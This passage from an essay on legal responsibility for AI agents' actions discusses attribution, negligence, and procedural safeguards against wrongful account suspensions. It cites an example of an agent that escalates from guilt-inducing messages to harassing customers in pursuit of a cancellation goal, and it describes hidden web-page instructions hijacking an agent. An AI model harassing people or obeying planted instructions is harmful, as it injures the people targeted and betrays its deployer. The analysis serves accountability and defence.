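Even a certain attribution doesn't settle whether Ana did anything wrong. Arbel and colleagues say that identifying the person in charge is a necessary first step, but the law may or may not then hold that person liable. They suggest that the owner of an AI-run company could be held responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The householder in their story tapped "Yes" to a faster connection and declined to review the technical details. That may have been careless, but it wasn't a decision to enter a defence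 contractor's network.

Chocron and colleagues separate deployers who intend harm from those who don't, but leave open whether the second group is responsible. In one of their examples, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-inducing messages work well, and escalates to harassment. The company didn't ask for harassment, but it chose the goal and could have checked the messages.

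The order for forty motors could have several explanations, all with the same attribution:

| Why the agent ordered forty | Evidence | Who may be at fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana typed 40 instead of 4 | Her instructions | Ana |
| The agent misread the quantity box | A correct instruction and page, then a wrong entry | The agent's developer, the model vendor, or Ana for setting no spending limit |
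| A hidden instruction hijacked the agent | The text of the page in the session | The attacker, and perhaps whoever left the agent unprotected |
| The shop didn't say that it sold motors in boxes of forty | The page as the agent saw it | The shop |

The probability in the decision rule must therefore be the probability of whatever justifies the action. To limit an agent's request rate, a vendor needs to know only that the account's agent is causing the problem, because a hijacked agent needs stopping as urgently as a malicious one. Damages may depend on whether Ana was careless. If the attribution is 99.98% certain but the chance that she was careless is only 40%, a negligence claim should fail. The same evidence would be enough under a rule that made deployers pay for their agents' mistakes regardless of fault, as employers often do for their employees' mistakes. Convicting someone of a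 serious crime usually also requires proof of intent, which a match between two logs can't provide.

A dishonest deployer could also use hijacking as an excuse by putting a hidden instruction on a web page, sending the agent there and blaming an unknown attacker. Investigators would need to find out who controlled the page and why the agent visited it. They would also need the text of the session, if the vendor still has it.

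### Protecting people from wrong attributions

A vendor that suspends accounts should publish how often it is wrong, with separate figures for different groups of customers. Suppose a vendor requires at least 90% of its suspensions to be correct, and it suspends 10,000 accounts. Of those accounts, 9,000 use private networks, and 1% of their suspensions are wrongful. The other 1,000 use shared networks, such as those in care homes and student housing, and 11% of their suspensions are wrongful. The vendor meets its standard overall, with 98% of suspensions correct, but falls short for people on shared networks, where only 89% are correct.

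Counting successful appeals would underestimate these errors, because many innocent customers will give up or open an account elsewhere. A better method is to have independent reviewers investigate a random sample of suspensions, including those that nobody challenged.

The customer should also see the evidence. Ana can't answer a notice that mentions only "suspicious activity". If the notice gives the time of the order, the records that matched and the estimated probability, she might be able to show that her computer was off or that someone had stolen her key. The vendor can remove other customers' data from the evidence, and it may need to keep a planted marker secret until the search is over.

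Human review helps only if the reviewer can change the outcome. The lawyer who phoned Gonzales reviewed the evidence and reached a sensible conclusion, but the lawsuit went ahead. A reviewer at a vendor should look for other explanations, such as a shared network or a hijacked agent, and have the authority to reject even a high-scoring match. A vendor that receives a shortlist from a marker search should start with this review, since nearly everyone on the list may be innocent.

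Nathan's order in the case of the 176 addresses is a good model for notice. It gave internet providers 60 days to notify their subscribers, who then had 60 days to contest the subpoena and could ask to do so anonymously. The providers couldn't release any names during that time, or while a challenge was pending. The order protected people from pressure to settle as well as from wrong judgments. Nathan cited a Virginia case in which defendants reported harassing calls demanding $2,900 to end the litigation.

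Such a process would be too slow to stop an agent that is causing harm now. A vendor could limit the agent's request rate immediately, notify the customer, and wait for a reply before closing the account. It should also preserve the relevant logs, as Nathan required the providers to do while a challenge was pending. Otherwise, the evidence that could clear Ana might disappear before she can use it.

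According to He and colleagues, any notice under the Chinese system would have to come from the legal authority that ordered the trace, because neither agency knows it has helped identify a person.

If Ana appeals, someone other than the original reviewer should decide, and a successful appeal should undo the consequences as well as the suspension. If the vendor has told ten shops that her agent was responsible, it needs to send all ten a correction. Otherwise, the shops may keep blocking her, and their records may count against her in the next investigation.

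Vendors may not adopt these safeguards voluntarily, because they don't bear most of the cost of their mistakes. Suppose losing an innocent customer costs a vendor $20, while leaving a harmful agent active costs it $180 in complaints. Considering only these costs, the vendor will suspend an account once the probability that it's responsible reaches 10%, even if a wrongful suspension costs the bakery thousands of dollars. Requiring vendors to compensate customers for wrongful suspensions would raise that threshold. The courts did something similar for Gonzales by ordering the film company to pay more than $17,000 of his legal fees. According to a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *IP Address Subscriber Isn’t Liable for Copyright Infringement by Users Sharing That IP Address*, the trial court expected the award to deter others from pursuing people without a reasonable factual basis.
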